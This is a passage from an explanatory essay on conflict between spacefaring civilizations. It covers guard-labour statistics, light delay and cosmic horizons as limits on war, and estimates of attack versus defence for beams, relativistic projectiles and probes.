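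The objection to counting the unemployed is stronger. Unemployment may well frighten people into working harder, but it has other causes too, and a recession can raise it without any increase in spending on guards. Geloso and Kufenko (2017), in *Inequality and Guard Labor, or Prohibition and Guard Labor?*, object to counting either prisoners or the unemployed. A prisoner's lost work is a real loss, but it differs in kind from a guard's wages, and adding the two makes an estimate of conflict waste hard to interpret.

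The total depends heavily on which groups are counted. Excluding supervisors and the unemployed lowers the American figure for 2002 from 26.1% to 5.6%, and also excluding prisoners lowers it to about 4%. A later article by Bowles and Jayadev, quoted in (Roughly) Daily's *Quis custodiet ipsos custodes?*, counts only police, soldiers, guards, arms makers and similar workers, who number 5.2 million, or between 3 and 4% of the American labour force. At the high end, Petach and Wilson (2024), in *The Rise of Guard Labor in the United States*, define guard labour as occupations devoted to getting work out of others, and find that it rose from 19.5% of the labour force in 1950 to 29.4% in 2017.

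Petach and Wilson also find more guard labour in parts of the United States with more unequal incomes. Geloso and Kufenko question how reliable that link is. Across the 50 states and the District of Columbia, they found that inequality predicted the number of security guards with one census measure of household income, but not with any of five other measures. Spending on drug prohibition was a more consistent predictor. A state that spent 1% more on it per person had 0.42 to 0.49% more guards relative to its population.

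The proposed explanation is that people in an illegal trade can't take their disputes to court, so they settle them by force, and the violence spreads until ordinary firms hire guards. A comparison of 51 places at one time can't establish this, just as a comparison of eight countries couldn't establish the effect of inequality. But the mechanism may also apply to spacefaring powers, since they would have no court either.

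### What the record implies for space

Most states at peace spend a few per cent of their output on their militaries, even though no world government protects them. The contest models produce figures this low only if little output is open to seizure or decisiveness is low. With two powers and a decisiveness of 1, the models match the world's military spending of 2.5% of output if only about 5% of output is open to seizure. If all output were open to seizure, decisiveness would have to be about 0.026. Either condition might also hold between distant galaxies, but we can't establish that from today's budgets.

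States also have protections that powers in space may lack. Nuclear weapons make it unusually cheap to deter an attack, as Jervis found for the United States. Alliances let small countries rely on large ones for defence. NATO's 32 members account for 55% of world military spending, but some of them spend well under 2% of their output. Alliances would be much less useful in space if allies were thousands of light years apart.

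A low share may mean that a country feels safe. Ukraine's share rose from 3.7% to 40% in nine years, Poland's more than doubled, and Taiwan, which spends 2.1%, has pledged to aim for 5% by 2030. SIPRI links the worldwide rise in 2025 to rearmament and heightened insecurity. The record therefore gives a range of shares for different levels of danger, and the right one for space depends on how dangerous the neighbours are. The record is also partly skewed towards survivors, since states that can't afford to defend themselves eventually drop out of it.

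Guarding at home could take more labour than defence against outsiders. In the United States in 2002, police, prison staff and private guards outnumbered everyone counted as military. Their work counts as waste from conflict between powers only if the factions they restrain could hold and defend their own resources. But an empire spanning a galaxy might contain many such factions, and even a single authority over everything would need to police them.

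The greatest weakness of any extrapolation is the shortness of the record. SIPRI's series covers 38 years and written history about 5,000, while a mature civilization might last ten billion. Suppose a certain kind of ruinous war breaks out at random, on average once every 5,000 years. There is a 37% chance that recorded history would contain no example, yet about two million such wars would occur in ten billion years. On the other hand, much of the danger on Earth came from new weapons and from states that grew at different speeds. Powers that had already invented everything worth inventing and settled everything within reach might have fewer reasons to fight than any state in the historical record.

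## Light delay and cosmic horizons as limits on war

Every war in that record took place on one planet. Ancient empires might not learn of an invasion for weeks or months, while missiles from a submarine can now destroy a capital within half an hour, as the online essay *Colder Wars* points out. Between stars, the delays last years or millions of years, and no invention will shorten them unless something can travel faster than light. These delays make it hard to hit a distant enemy, watch a rival, direct a fleet or keep a treaty.

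### Aiming at old light

An attacker sees its target as it was when the light left. A beam fired at that moment takes just as long to arrive, so by then the attacker's information is out of date by twice the light-travel time. For a target in Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, the total delay is 5 million years.

A target can use this time to be somewhere else. If its speed changes by v just after the light leaves, it ends up as much as

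v × 2d/c

from where the attacker expects it, where d is the distance between them and c is the speed of light. The table gives the result for a change of 1 km/s, which ordinary rockets can already manage. An astronomical unit (AU) is the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

| Distance from the attacker | Light-travel time | Age of the aim on arrival | Possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth to Mars, at its farthest | 22 minutes | 44 minutes | 2,600 km |
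| Earth to Neptune | 4 hours | 8 hours | 30,000 km |
| Earth to Alpha Centauri | 4.4 years | 8.7 years | about 2 AU |
| One side of the Milky Way to the other | 100,000 years | 200,000 years | 0.7 light years |
| Milky Way to Andromeda | 2.5 million years | 5 million years | 17 light years |
| Milky Way to the Virgo cluster | 50 million years | 100 million years | 330 light years |

A space habitat near Mars could dodge by less than the radius of Mars. One at Alpha Centauri could be on the far side of its star, but the attacker would still know which star it was near. One in Andromeda could be anywhere in a sphere so large that, if centered on the Sun, it would contain several dozen stars. These figures ignore gravity. A star's gravity bends the path of anything orbiting it, but a galaxy's gravity matters less here because the 5 million years light takes to reach Andromeda and return is a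 small part of one orbit around a galaxy.

The volume in which the target could be hiding grows with the cube of the distance, but a beam hits everything along its path, so the attacker only has to cover a disc, whose area grows with the square. For a habitat in Andromeda, that disc is still 34 light years across. The entire light of the Milky Way, which Ord puts at 4 × 10³⁷ watts, would deliver about 500 watts per square metre if spread over it, less than half the strength of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

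The attacker could also sweep a narrow beam across the disc. Suppose that destroying a habitat takes a gigajoule per square metre, enough to boil away about 40 cm of water. Covering the disc would take the whole galaxy's output for about three weeks, or 8 × 10⁴³ joules. A habitat of a billion tonnes needs only about 5 × 10¹⁷ joules to change its speed by 1 km/s. Sweeping the whole face of a galaxy to hit every habitat in it would take more than half a million years. No sensible attacker would use that much energy, so these figures are more useful as evidence against firing blindly than as an estimate of the offence-defence ratio.

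Planets and stars can't dodge like this. They follow orbits that an attacker can predict millions of years ahead, and anything that stays close to them is almost as easy to find. Dodging also works only if the attacker doesn't know how the target will move, so it doesn't protect a habitat that follows a published timetable.

### How much warning a target gets

A projectile that can steer doesn't have to rely on old light, because it can update its aim as it approaches. The target needs time to see such a weapon and respond. In the interview *Anders Sandberg on war in space, whether civilizations age*, Sandberg gives the example of a missile fired at someone on Mars, who would have months to move away; faster weapons leave much less time.

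Suppose an object sets out from distance d at a fraction b of the speed of light. The light from the launch arrives after d/c, and the object itself arrives after d/(bc). The most warning that anyone at the target can have is the difference,

(d/c) × (1/b − 1).

| Launched from | b = 0.1 | b = 0.5 | b = 0.9 | b = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One light-hour away (about 7 AU) | 9 hours | 1 hour | 400 seconds | 36 seconds |
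| Alpha Centauri | 40 years | 4.4 years | 6 months | 16 days |
| The other side of the Milky Way | 900,000 years | 100,000 years | 11,000 years | 1,000 years |
| Andromeda | 22.5 million years | 2.5 million years | 278,000 years | 25,000 years |

In a 2026 talk on intergalactic war, Rob Wiblin gives a similar figure of up to 250,000 years of warning for a projectile from Andromeda at 0.9c. Over billions of light years, the expansion of space slows the projectile's progress and lengthens the warning, so the formula gives a minimum warning time.

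Extra speed effectively reduces the warning. Going from 0.9c to 0.99c takes nearly five times as much energy per kilogram and cuts the warning to an eleventh. Even closer to the speed of light, each doubling of the energy cuts the warning to about a quarter.

All these times assume that the target sees the launch. If it first detects the object at a shorter distance, that distance replaces d. In *MAD with aliens?*, a paper on whether the logic of mutual assured destruction applies between civilizations, Korhonen (2013) considers a simple interstellar probe heading for Earth at 0.12c. A telescope like Hubble might detect its heat at 10 to 20 AU. Korhonen puts the warning at 12 to 24 hours, roughly the probe's flight time from that distance. Subtracting the light's travel time to Earth leaves 10 to 20 hours, and a probe built to be hard to detect would leave less.

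Sensors placed far out in space can't give more warning than the formula allows. A sensor beside the launch site would detect the launch immediately, but its message would travel home at the speed of light, alongside the light from the launch. A sensor one light year from home that spots an object passing at 0.99c would give its owner less than four days' warning, because the object follows so closely behind the alert. Distant sensors can still detect objects too faint to see from home, which brings the actual warning time closer to the maximum without raising that maximum. An armed outpost, however, could act without waiting for orders.

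The same geometry makes a fast-growing civilization hard to notice. If its leading ships travel at a fraction b of the speed of light, they have covered that fraction of the distance to an observer by the time light from the first launch arrives. In Ord's example, a civilization expanding at half the speed of light is already halfway here when we first see it, and from then on its frontier appears to approach at the full speed of light. If it expanded at 0.99c from a billion light years away, we would have about 10 million years' notice, or 1% of the time its light took to reach us, ignoring the expansion of space.

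Distance can protect a habitat even from weapons that travel close to the speed of light and that nobody sees coming. If the habitat changes course at random every few centuries, it doesn't need to know that anyone has fired at it, because a shot from far enough away will probably miss. Warning matters mostly against weapons that can follow the habitat, and those have to travel slower than light.

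### The cosmic event horizon

The accelerating expansion that limits the cosmic endowment also makes attacks impossible between powers that are far enough apart. In the standard model of cosmology, the distances between groups of galaxies will eventually double about every 12 billion years. Light crossing this growing space passes fewer and fewer galaxies as time goes on. A signal sent now can reach only a limited number of them, even if it travels forever.

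The *cosmic event horizon* is the distance beyond which nothing sent now can ever arrive. Ord puts it at 16.5 billion light years, measured to where galaxies are today, and calls everything inside it the affectable universe. We can see much further, out to 46.4 billion light years, because that light set out when the universe was smaller. So less than 5% of observable galaxies are still within reach. Some of the reachable galaxies are already receding faster than light, but a signal can catch them because the expansion carries it along too.

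Ord also calculates that a traveller who wants to come home again can go only half as far, 8.2 billion light years. Together with the horizon itself, this limit determines what kind of conflict two powers could have if both set out today:

| Distance between the two powers | Possible contact |
|---|---|
| Up to 8.2 billion light years | Either can send something and receive a reply |
| 8.2 to 16.5 billion | Either can reach the other, but no reply can return |
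| 16.5 to 33 billion | Neither can reach the other, but their ships could meet in between |
| Over 33 billion | None |

These distances assume travel at the speed of light. Ships moving at half that speed could go only half as far. A civilization that set out billions of years ago could have reached much farther.

The second row implies that a power 10 billion light years away could destroy something here and nothing we sent back would ever reach it, so we could not deter it by threatening to retaliate. The attacker would also never learn whether the attack had worked, receive a ransom or bring anything home. It would gain only if it valued the destruction for its own sake or sent settlers to live in what it captured. Only about 2 billion of the 20 billion affectable galaxies are close enough for threats and bargains to work in both directions, and even there one exchange could take many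 billions of years.

The reachable region shrinks with time. Ord calculates that after about 150 billion years, each gravitationally bound group or cluster of galaxies will be cut off from all the others. Earlier estimates were 100 and 175 billion years. If ships were limited to 2% of the speed of light, our own group would be isolated sooner, after about 80 billion years. Ord uses the separation of the groups to divide history into an era of connection, when war or ideology can spread from one group to others, and an era of isolation, when a disaster stays within the group where it began.

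Isolation ends conflict between galaxy groups but not within them. Gravity holds the 55 galaxies of our Local Group together, so its members will always be able to reach one another. The Milky Way and Andromeda will have merged by the time the group is alone, and the remaining dwarf galaxies will have joined them by about 450 billion years from now. Two powers that start 2.5 million light years apart would end up in the same galaxy, without most of the protection that distance gave them.

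How much the horizon reduces defensive overhead depends on when a power uses its resources. Suppose a single power owns a whole group, uses its resources evenly over ten trillion years, and spends 5% of its output on guarding against other groups until they become unreachable. It loses less than 0.1% of the total. If it uses everything in the first ten billion years, it loses the full 5%, because its resources run out long before the other groups become unreachable. Ord thinks most computing could happen in the era of isolation, when a colder universe may allow far more of it per unit of energy, although other researchers have questioned the benefit of waiting. A power that waits would also have to guard its unused resources until then, and a full stockpile is a more tempting target than a small, steady flow of output.

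All this depends on what dark energy is. Cosmologists describe it with a number called w, its pressure divided by its energy density, and measurements put w within about 10% of −1, the value in the standard model. If w is between −1 and −1/3, there would still be a limit on how many galaxies anyone could reach. If it is above −1/3, there would be no limit, and Ord expects that an expanding civilization would eventually run into others on every side. If it is below −1, the expansion of the universe would tear apart galaxies, planets and finally atoms. Krauss and Starkman's *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* raises the possibility that strong gravity could bend or connect space in ways that let information cross what looks like a barrier, but nobody has shown that this can happen.

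### Why delay also makes peace harder

Distance helps protect a power from its rivals, but it also makes agreements to limit arms harder to enforce. If one power cheats, the other learns of it only when the light arrives, and its response takes at least as long to travel back. The cheater therefore goes unchallenged for at least 8.7 years if the two powers are at the Sun and Alpha Centauri, and for about 5 million years if they are in the Milky Way and Andromeda.

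Whether the threat of punishment deters a power from breaking a treaty depends on how long that power expects to last. Suppose it gains one unit a year by cheating until the response arrives, and loses one unit a year from then on. If its risk of collapse is the same every year and it cares equally about all the years it survives, it does better by keeping the treaty only if it has a better than even chance of surviving until the response arrives. Sandberg fitted curves to data on past civilizations and found that their risk of collapse was constant in this way, so each has a half-life, the time it has an even chance of surviving. Light takes about 5 million years to travel to Andromeda and back, so a treaty with a power there would need both sides to have a half-life longer than that, a thousand times the length of written history. An AI system that can copy and repair itself might last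 that long, but its treaty partner would have to trust that it would.

Light delay also limits inspection, since a telescope in the Milky Way can show only whether a rival in Andromeda was keeping an agreement 2.5 million years ago. Korhonen argues that a civilization confined to one star system could never be sure that a distant neighbour wasn't planning an attack, and that its vulnerability might make it fear the worst.

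Attacks in space are also harder to attribute. *Colder Wars* contrasts this with nuclear deterrence on Earth, where satellites can trace a missile to its launch site and isotopes in the fallout can identify who made the bomb. A hostile power in space could throw a comet from the victim's own Kuiper Belt, the ring of icy bodies beyond Neptune, or steal one from a third power's system. The victim might then retaliate against the wrong party. Other civilizations' telescopes may have recorded the launch, but asking for their records means waiting for signals to make another round trip, and whoever ordered the attack may be long gone before the answer comes.

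A power may have just as much trouble controlling its own side. British and American soldiers fought the Battle of New Orleans in January 1815, two weeks after their negotiators had signed a peace treaty in Ghent, because the news hadn't crossed the Atlantic. After a ceasefire between the Milky Way and Andromeda, beams already in flight could keep arriving for up to 2.5 million years. Slower projectiles would keep arriving for even longer unless they could receive an order to turn away. Korhonen expects distant colonies to decide for themselves whether to fight their neighbours, so a power could end up at war without choosing to. Sandberg notes that on the largest scales, the expansion of space means one part of a civilization could never tell another that it had declared war.

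Light delay also makes agreements difficult. Sandberg told 80,000 Hours that if one side of an intergalactic civilization made a deal with aliens, the news might take a billion years to reach the other side, which could have promised something incompatible in the meantime. Sandberg suggests settling common standards before anyone leaves, although it is harder to say whether those could amount to a central government. Ord estimates, however, that neighbouring groups of galaxies could exchange hundreds of messages and replies before they lose contact.

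Slow wars are safer in one respect. Nuclear powers on Earth keep missiles ready to launch within minutes, so a false alarm or a saboteur could start a war. Korhonen points out that when weapons take decades or centuries to arrive, a victim whose forces survive the first attack gains little by hitting back immediately. It can spend a year finding out whether, for example, the destruction of its colony was an accident.

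## Weapons and defences between galaxies

Distance slows a war between galaxies but doesn't determine who would win. In November 2025 the AI researcher Beren Millidge published an analysis of a war between the Milky Way and Andromeda, each home to a galaxy-wide (Kardashev III) civilization. Millidge concluded that defence is strongly favoured, and that the attacker would have to use far more resources than the defender and more than it could hope to gain by conquest. Wiblin brought the argument to a wider audience in the 2026 talk on intergalactic war.

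The two powers in this analysis have similar resources, have already invented everything useful, and can't break the known laws of physics. Millidge leaves out diplomacy, espionage, hacking and propaganda. Andromeda is so close that attacking would be harder between almost any other pair of galaxies. Millidge is not a physicist. Some of the essay's figures are wrong by factors of hundreds or thousands, and correcting them doesn't always help the defender.

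### Beams

A laser gives no warning, because the first light to reach the target is the attack itself. The damage depends on how tightly the attacker can focus the beam. Even a perfect beam spreads out as it travels, and the radius of the spot it makes is

1.22 × wavelength × distance / width of the laser array.

To focus light of one micrometre onto a spot 300 km in radius at Andromeda's distance, an array has to be about 10¹¹ metres (0.6 AU) wide, nearly the width of Mercury's orbit. Millidge expected arrays only thousands of kilometres wide to hit spots a few hundred kilometres across. *The Local Galactic Transient Survey Applied to an Optical Search for Directed Intelligence* (Thomas, LeBaron and colleagues, 2025) treats an array about 0.6 AU wide as the work of roughly a Kardashev II civilization. A Kardashev III civilization could build one around every star.

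Two online critiques overstate how hard such lasers are to build. *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?* calls for an array of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ metres, at least a thousand times wider than necessary. *The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection* (2026) gives laser spot sizes about a thousand times too large and dismisses lasers between galaxies as ineffective.

The table shows what an attacker could do with the whole output of one Sun-like star, 4 × 10²⁶ watts. It gives intensities as multiples of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

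| Width of the array | Radius of the spot in Andromeda | Intensity at the target | Intensity at the array |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 km | 29 million km | 110 | 380 billion |
| 10,000 km | 2.9 million km | 11,000 | 3.8 billion |
| 100,000 km | 290,000 km | 1.1 million | 38 million |
| 0.6 AU | 300 km | 1 trillion | 40 |

A narrow array could do plenty of damage if it could withstand its own light. Withstanding that light is a better reason to build a wide array than focusing the light on a tiny spot.

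Millidge and Wiblin also imagine many stars firing together to deliver 10³⁵ watts. That would take about 250 million stars like the Sun, which together emit a four-hundredth of the Milky Way's light. At that power, delivering enough energy to pull the Earth apart, 2.2 × 10³² joules, would take about 2 milliseconds. Both say microseconds, but that would require the light of the entire galaxy. One Sun-like star could deliver the same energy in under a week.

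Coordinating so many beams would be slow, since an order can take 100,000 years to cross a galaxy. The first critique concludes that a galaxy can't act as a single phased array during a battle, with all its emitters keeping their light waves in step. But separate beams don't have to be in step to hit targets on predictable orbits. Each star only has to follow a timetable that the attacker sent out long before. The attacker couldn't change the plan quickly, since even within one array 0.6 AU wide, light takes five minutes to cross from one side to the other.

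Dust could weaken the beam, and gravity, the bigger problem, could spoil its aim. By Thomas and colleagues' figures, dust inside the two galaxies could absorb nearly half of the light, while Millidge expected almost no losses. Larchenkova, Lutovinov and Lyskova (2017), in *Influence of the Galactic gravitational field on the positional accuracy of extragalactic sources*, calculate that the Milky Way's moving stars bend passing light unpredictably by about 5 millionths of an arcsecond, and by ten times as much towards the galactic centre. If the stars responsible were 1,000 light years from the target, the smaller deflection would make the beam miss by about 230,000 km. The attacker also has to predict where the target's star will be after 5 million years of gravitational pull from nearby stars.

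None of this would protect a target that stays near its star. Suppose the attacker can predict the target's position only to within 1 AU, and needs a gigajoule per square metre to destroy it, the figure used earlier for a habitat. Covering the whole disc in which the target could lie would take two days of one star's output. Destroying a Dyson swarm at the distance of Mercury's orbit would take about seven hours of that output. If every star in one galaxy were used to fire at a counterpart in the other, the attacking galaxy could therefore wreck nearly all the other's fixed infrastructure in a first strike, using less than a day of its stars' output. The attacker's own swarms are just as exposed, so a defender that had kept a few hidden arrays in reserve could do the same in return.

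Wiblin and Millidge recommend that a defender give up fixed infrastructure, lift the hydrogen out of its stars and share it among billions of habitats on randomly changing orbits. Millidge says attacking such a civilization would be "like trying to punch holes in a fog".

Dispersal may not be enough by itself. Sweeping the whole face of a galaxy would take half a million years of full output, but that is only about 0.005% of what a galaxy produces in ten billion years, so a patient attacker could do it. The defender's best answer may be armour. A gigajoule per square metre can boil away about 40 centimetres of ice, so 40 metres of ice on the side facing Andromeda would raise the energy the attacker needs a hundredfold, to about 0.5% of the ten-billion-year total. For a billion-tonne habitat with a face of one square kilometre, the ice would add 4% to its mass. News of the first hits would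 also cross the galaxy well before the sweep did, which would give most habitats time to prepare.

Millidge's other suggestion, to shelter behind a black hole, is probably a mistake. A black hole's gravity focuses passing light, so a habitat behind it could receive more of the beam instead of less, as noted in the first critique.

Black holes would also make poor weapons. The second critique considers aiming the jet of a giant black hole at another galaxy. Even a jet that spread by only one degree would be about 44,000 light years wide after travelling from Andromeda to the Milky Way, and would deliver about a twenty-millionth of the intensity of sunlight. Changing the jet's direction could take millions of years.

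### Relativistic projectiles

A *relativistic projectile* is an object fired at a large fraction of the speed of light to destroy its target by impact alone. If it carries sensors and small engines, it can map the enemy galaxy during the last tens of thousands of years of its flight and steer towards a habitat that a beam would miss.

The energy of the impact is

(γ − 1)mc², where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²).

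At 0.9c, γ is 2.29 and each kilogram of a projectile has 1.2 × 10¹⁷ joules of kinetic energy, equal to 28 megatons of TNT. The attacker has to supply all of this energy at launch, but one Sun-like star produces enough to launch more than three million one-tonne projectiles at 0.9c every second, if none is wasted.

The defender only has to push the projectile off course, and research on asteroids shows that this can take little energy. *Orbital Simulations on Deflecting Near-Earth Objects by Directed Energy* (Zhang, Walsh et al., 2016) simulates a laser of about 20 kilowatts that boils material off a 325-metre asteroid, so that the escaping vapour pushes it sideways. A thrust of 2 newtons over 15 years moves the asteroid by two Earth radii. The total energy is about that of a very small nuclear bomb.

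A projectile at 0.9c leaves the defender much less time. Suppose the defender first sees it at a distance of one light-hour and wants it to miss by 100 km. The light takes an hour to arrive, by which time the projectile has covered nine tenths of the distance. A laser beam fired immediately meets it about three minutes later, with about 210 seconds left before impact. The beam must therefore give it a sideways speed of about 475 metres per second. Because the projectile's momentum is γ times the Newtonian value, this takes an impulse of about 1,090 newton-seconds per kilogram.

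The energy required depends on how much push each watt of laser power produces. *Optimal Solutions to Deflect Earth Crossing Objects Using Laser* (Verma, Shribharath B. and Kothari, 2025) gives figures for light pressure alone and for ablation, in which the laser boils off the surface.

| Method | Push per watt | Energy to deflect 1 kg | Launch energy divided by deflection energy |
|---|---|---|---|
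| Light pressure | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ newtons | 1.6 × 10¹¹ joules | 700,000 |
| Ablation, weakest | 10⁻⁴ newtons | 1.1 × 10⁷ joules | 10 billion |
| Ablation, strongest | 10⁻² newtons | 1.1 × 10⁵ joules | 1 trillion |

These figures come from work on slow objects and assume that all the light hits. The lasers must also be well off to one side, since a laser at the target would mostly slow the projectile rather than deflect it. But the margin is so wide that large errors wouldn't reverse the result. The first critique's objection is that deflecting a billion-kilogram projectile would take 10²⁰ joules. That figure assumes a 4,000-second push, which ignores the light delay, but it is still less than a millionth of the projectile's energy.

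Early detection matters more than energy. If the laser vaporises a one-tonne projectile with 210 seconds left, and the vapour spreads at 1 km/s, the cloud still arrives at 0.9c and delivers about 0.8 gigajoules per square metre, nearly enough to destroy the habitat. At one light year, a sideways speed of 5 cm per second would be enough for the same 100 km miss. The projectile could easily correct its course, so the defender would also have to disable the projectile's engines or blind its sensors.

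It is uncertain whether the defender can see it that far away. Attackers would keep their projectiles cold and dark, but collisions with gas heat anything that moves this fast. *Detectability of Thermal Emission from Sub-Relativistic Objects* (Hoang and Loeb, 2020) estimates that the James Webb Space Telescope could spot an object moving at a tenth of the speed of light at 100 AU if it were a few hundred metres across, and at 1 AU if it were only half a metre across, roughly the size of a tonne of iron. Spotting a projectile at 1 AU would give less than a minute's warning if it were moving at 0.9c. A galactic civilization would have far larger telescopes, and *Limits and Signatures of Relativistic Spaceflight* (Yurtsever and Wilkinson, 2015) also proposes finding large relativistic craft by the microwave background radiation that bounces off them.

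Dust might protect a habitat with fewer resources than lasers would need. When a projectile moving at 0.9c hits one gram of dust, the collision releases the energy of 28 kilotons of TNT, all supplied by the attacker. *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (2026), a later essay by Millidge, treats hitting a gram-sized clump at this speed as catastrophic for a probe. It estimates that even on a peaceful journey, each tonne of payload would need 10 to 50 tonnes of shielding and other equipment. A screen 100 km in radius, with one gram-sized grain per square metre, would weigh only about 30,000 tonnes. It would have to float far ahead of the habitat so that the wreckage had time to spread.

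The attacker can respond by breaking each projectile into pieces shortly before it arrives. A tonne split into a million one-gram pieces could cover a disc 100 km in radius, with about 30 pieces per square kilometre. The 100 km miss would then no longer protect the target, and most of the pieces would pass between the grains of a coarse screen. A finer screen, with a milligram grain in every square centimetre, would weigh ten times as much, but still only 0.03% of the mass of a billion-tonne habitat.

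Swarms are the most serious challenge to Millidge's conclusion. Millidge suggests that a laser system around one star could deal with hundreds or thousands of projectiles a second. One attacking star could launch over three million a second, so if both sides committed the same number of stars, the defence would be overwhelmed. The attacker could also launch for a thousand years, sending slightly slower projectiles first so that they all arrived together. One star could build up a wave of 10¹⁷ projectiles, using about a tenth of the mass of Ceres, the largest asteroid.

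The defender has enough energy to deflect the swarm. Even with the weakest ablation in the table, one star could power the deflection of about 4 × 10¹⁶ one-tonne projectiles a second if the defender could find and hit every one. The outcome depends on how many targets the defender can track and aim at, which could be anywhere from Millidge's thousand to that limit. A star could power thousands of separate laser systems, and a defender that spots the swarm early can spread the work over years. The defence may well hold, but the huge difference in energy doesn't prove that it will.

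### Invasion fleets and self-replicating probes

Conquest requires the attacker to stop at its destination, and stopping takes a lot of fuel. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated the mass a probe would need at launch to slow a 30-gram payload with rockets. Expressed per kilogram delivered, the results are:

| Speed | Antimatter rocket | Fusion rocket | Fission rocket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5c | 2.6 kg | 670 kg | 1 million kg |
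| 0.8c | 7 kg | 450,000 kg | 10¹² kg |
| 0.99c | 107 kg | 4 × 10¹³ kg | 10²⁹ kg |

Wiblin therefore understates the attacker's difficulty in saying that the equipment for slowing down roughly doubles the load. A fleet with fusion rockets would have to travel at half the speed of light or less, so a defender that saw the launch would have millions of years of warning.

A ship can also slow down without using fuel, for example with a magnetic sail, which pushes against the thin gas and magnetic fields it passes through. Armstrong and Sandberg left magnetic sails out to keep their estimates cautious, and the first critique faults Millidge for relying too heavily on the rocket equation. Millidge did consider such sails, but argued that they would also reveal the ship, because its energy of motion has to go somewhere.

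How visible a ship is as it slows down depends on its size. A 100,000-tonne warship slowing from 0.8c over a thousand years gives off about 2 × 10¹⁴ watts, roughly ten times the power humanity uses today. Wiblin compares an arriving fleet to a giant beacon, which seems fair for ships this large. But a 30-gram replicator with a light enough sail would give off only about 57 kilowatts, no more than a small car engine. A telescope 1,000 km wide might catch 200 photons a second from it at a distance of one light year, and about one a minute at 100 light years. A fusion rocket would be much brighter, at around 140 megawatts.

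Small self-replicating probes are therefore the more plausible invaders. A probe that landed unnoticed could multiply and eventually build lasers hundreds or thousands of light years from their targets, instead of millions. Most probes would never get that far. *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* estimates that each galaxy would require 100 to 1,000 of them even without opposition. But in about 15 milliseconds, a Sun-like star produces enough energy to launch a thousand 50-tonne probes at 0.9c, so the attacker could lose nearly all of them and still succeed.

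The defender has to find the survivors before they multiply. Armstrong and Sandberg describe a cautious design from 1980 that weighs 500 tons and takes 500 years to copy itself. If each copy did the same, there would be about a million after 10,000 years, with a combined mass of about 500 million tons. A watchful defender could respond to growth that slow, even if messages took thousands of years to arrive. If copying took one year, the same growth would take 20 years. Wiblin thinks galaxy-wide monitoring could eliminate such infestations, but admits that it would have to work almost perfectly during a bombardment aimed partly at the monitors.

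### Unequal and unprepared powers

According to the first critique, Millidge's result is circular because it assumes that the two sides are equal. That seems too strong, since a defender could have a large advantage against an equal attacker, and the deflection figures suggest that it does. But real rivals probably aren't equal. Two civilizations that began independently could easily differ in age by many millions of years, and the older one might own thousands of galaxies. With a thousand galaxies, it could complete the sweep against unarmoured habitats in about 500 years, or send a thousand times as many projectiles. It wouldn't necessarily have better technology, since both civilizations might already have reached the limits of physics.

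Preparation may matter even more than size. A civilization that has just finished its Dyson swarms is rich but completely exposed, and beams can destroy the swarms before it knows it has an enemy. Millidge accepts that wiping out a young civilization could take few resources. Wiblin adds that humanity is even more vulnerable because it lives on a single planet whose path others can predict far into the future. Any nearby Kardashev III civilization could have found life on Earth long ago, so the absence of an attack in a billion years is some evidence that no such civilization is both close and inclined to wipe out others.

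Wiblin and Millidge also make an exception for attackers that want to destroy a rival for its own sake, although Wiblin expects that even these attackers could often get what they want with fewer resources by trading. They would also risk drawing others into the war, because it would be visible from other galaxies.

Hacking and propaganda could change the calculations more than lasers could. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Sandberg describes a trade-off between information and energy. An attacker who knows exactly where an enemy is can use a single shot, one who knows less needs a machine gun, and one who knows even less has to blow up the whole neighbourhood. An attacker who knows what the enemy thinks might need only a persuasive letter. For this reason, Sandberg worries more about computer viruses and clever ideas than about explosions. Millidge expects mature computer security to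 favour the defender as well, because cryptography does. But a message travels at the speed of light and takes almost no resources to send, and the sender doesn't have to locate a habitat that is listening for it.

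## War within a galaxy or a solar system

The argument that defenders would have the advantage in a war between the Milky Way and Andromeda depends heavily on the 2.5 million light years between them. Millidge (2025) considers attack and defence "much more finely balanced" in wars between neighbouring star systems or factions within one galaxy, with only a small advantage for the defender. At these shorter distances, a beam reaches its target years or centuries after the attacker last saw it, instead of millions of years. Defenders also get less warning of projectiles and have to pick them out from everything else moving inside their own galaxy.

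### Neighbouring stars

Dodging protects a habitat far less at short range, because the area where it could be shrinks with the square of the distance. The table again assumes that a habitat changes its speed by 1 km/s just after the light leaves, and that a gigajoule per square metre destroys it. It shows how long the entire output of one Sun-like star would take to deliver that much energy per square metre everywhere the habitat could be.

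| Distance between attacker and habitat | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Milky Way to Andromeda | 6 billion years |
| 1,000 light years | 1,000 years |
| 100 light years | 10 years |
| Earth to Alpha Centauri | 1 week |
| Earth to Neptune | less than a hundredth of a second |

An attacker at Alpha Centauri could hit habitats without locating each one, by sweeping everything closer to the Sun than Neptune with about five years of its star's output. Armour of 40 metres of ice would raise that to 500 years, still a tiny fraction of the billions of years a star shines. But the defenders would see the first hits within hours and could fire back with the Sun's output, and the attacker's own collectors would be just as easy to hit. At this range, a power's safety therefore depends more on its ability to retaliate than on hiding.

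Jordan Stone guesses that in a war between two stars with complete Dyson swarms, the defender has a fivefold advantage, or perhaps a twentyfold one. With a fivefold advantage, a defender could hold off a rival's entire output with a fifth of its own. Stone expects a field of debris around the star to absorb the first shots and give some warning, and thinks replacing collectors takes fewer resources than sending weapons between stars. An attacker 100 light years away would also have to wait a century after its weapons arrived to learn whether they had worked. These are judgements rather than calculations, and both ratios are far below the factors of thousands that seemed possible between galaxies.

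Stone also expects the balance between attack and defense to change as a system develops. For roughly the first 20 years after arriving, settlers have only small craft and no swarm, and attackers have a large advantage. Once a civilization can lift matter out of its star and spread its power plants widely, it no longer depends on a fixed target.

### The case for striking first

In *Colder Wars*, the essayist Gwern Branwen argues that war between stars would repeat the early Cold War in a more dangerous form. At that time, some American strategists wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had many nuclear weapons. Their case depended on four premises: attacks could come from all sides at once, each would be devastating, nothing could stop them, and the victim would get too little warning to respond. Branwen thinks all four hold even more strongly in space.

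Space has no equivalent of the valleys and mountain passes that armies have to use, so an attack could come from any direction and a defender has to watch the whole sky. The Kuiper Belt alone contains an estimated 70,000 bodies more than 100 km across, and an intruder might push any of them towards the Sun.

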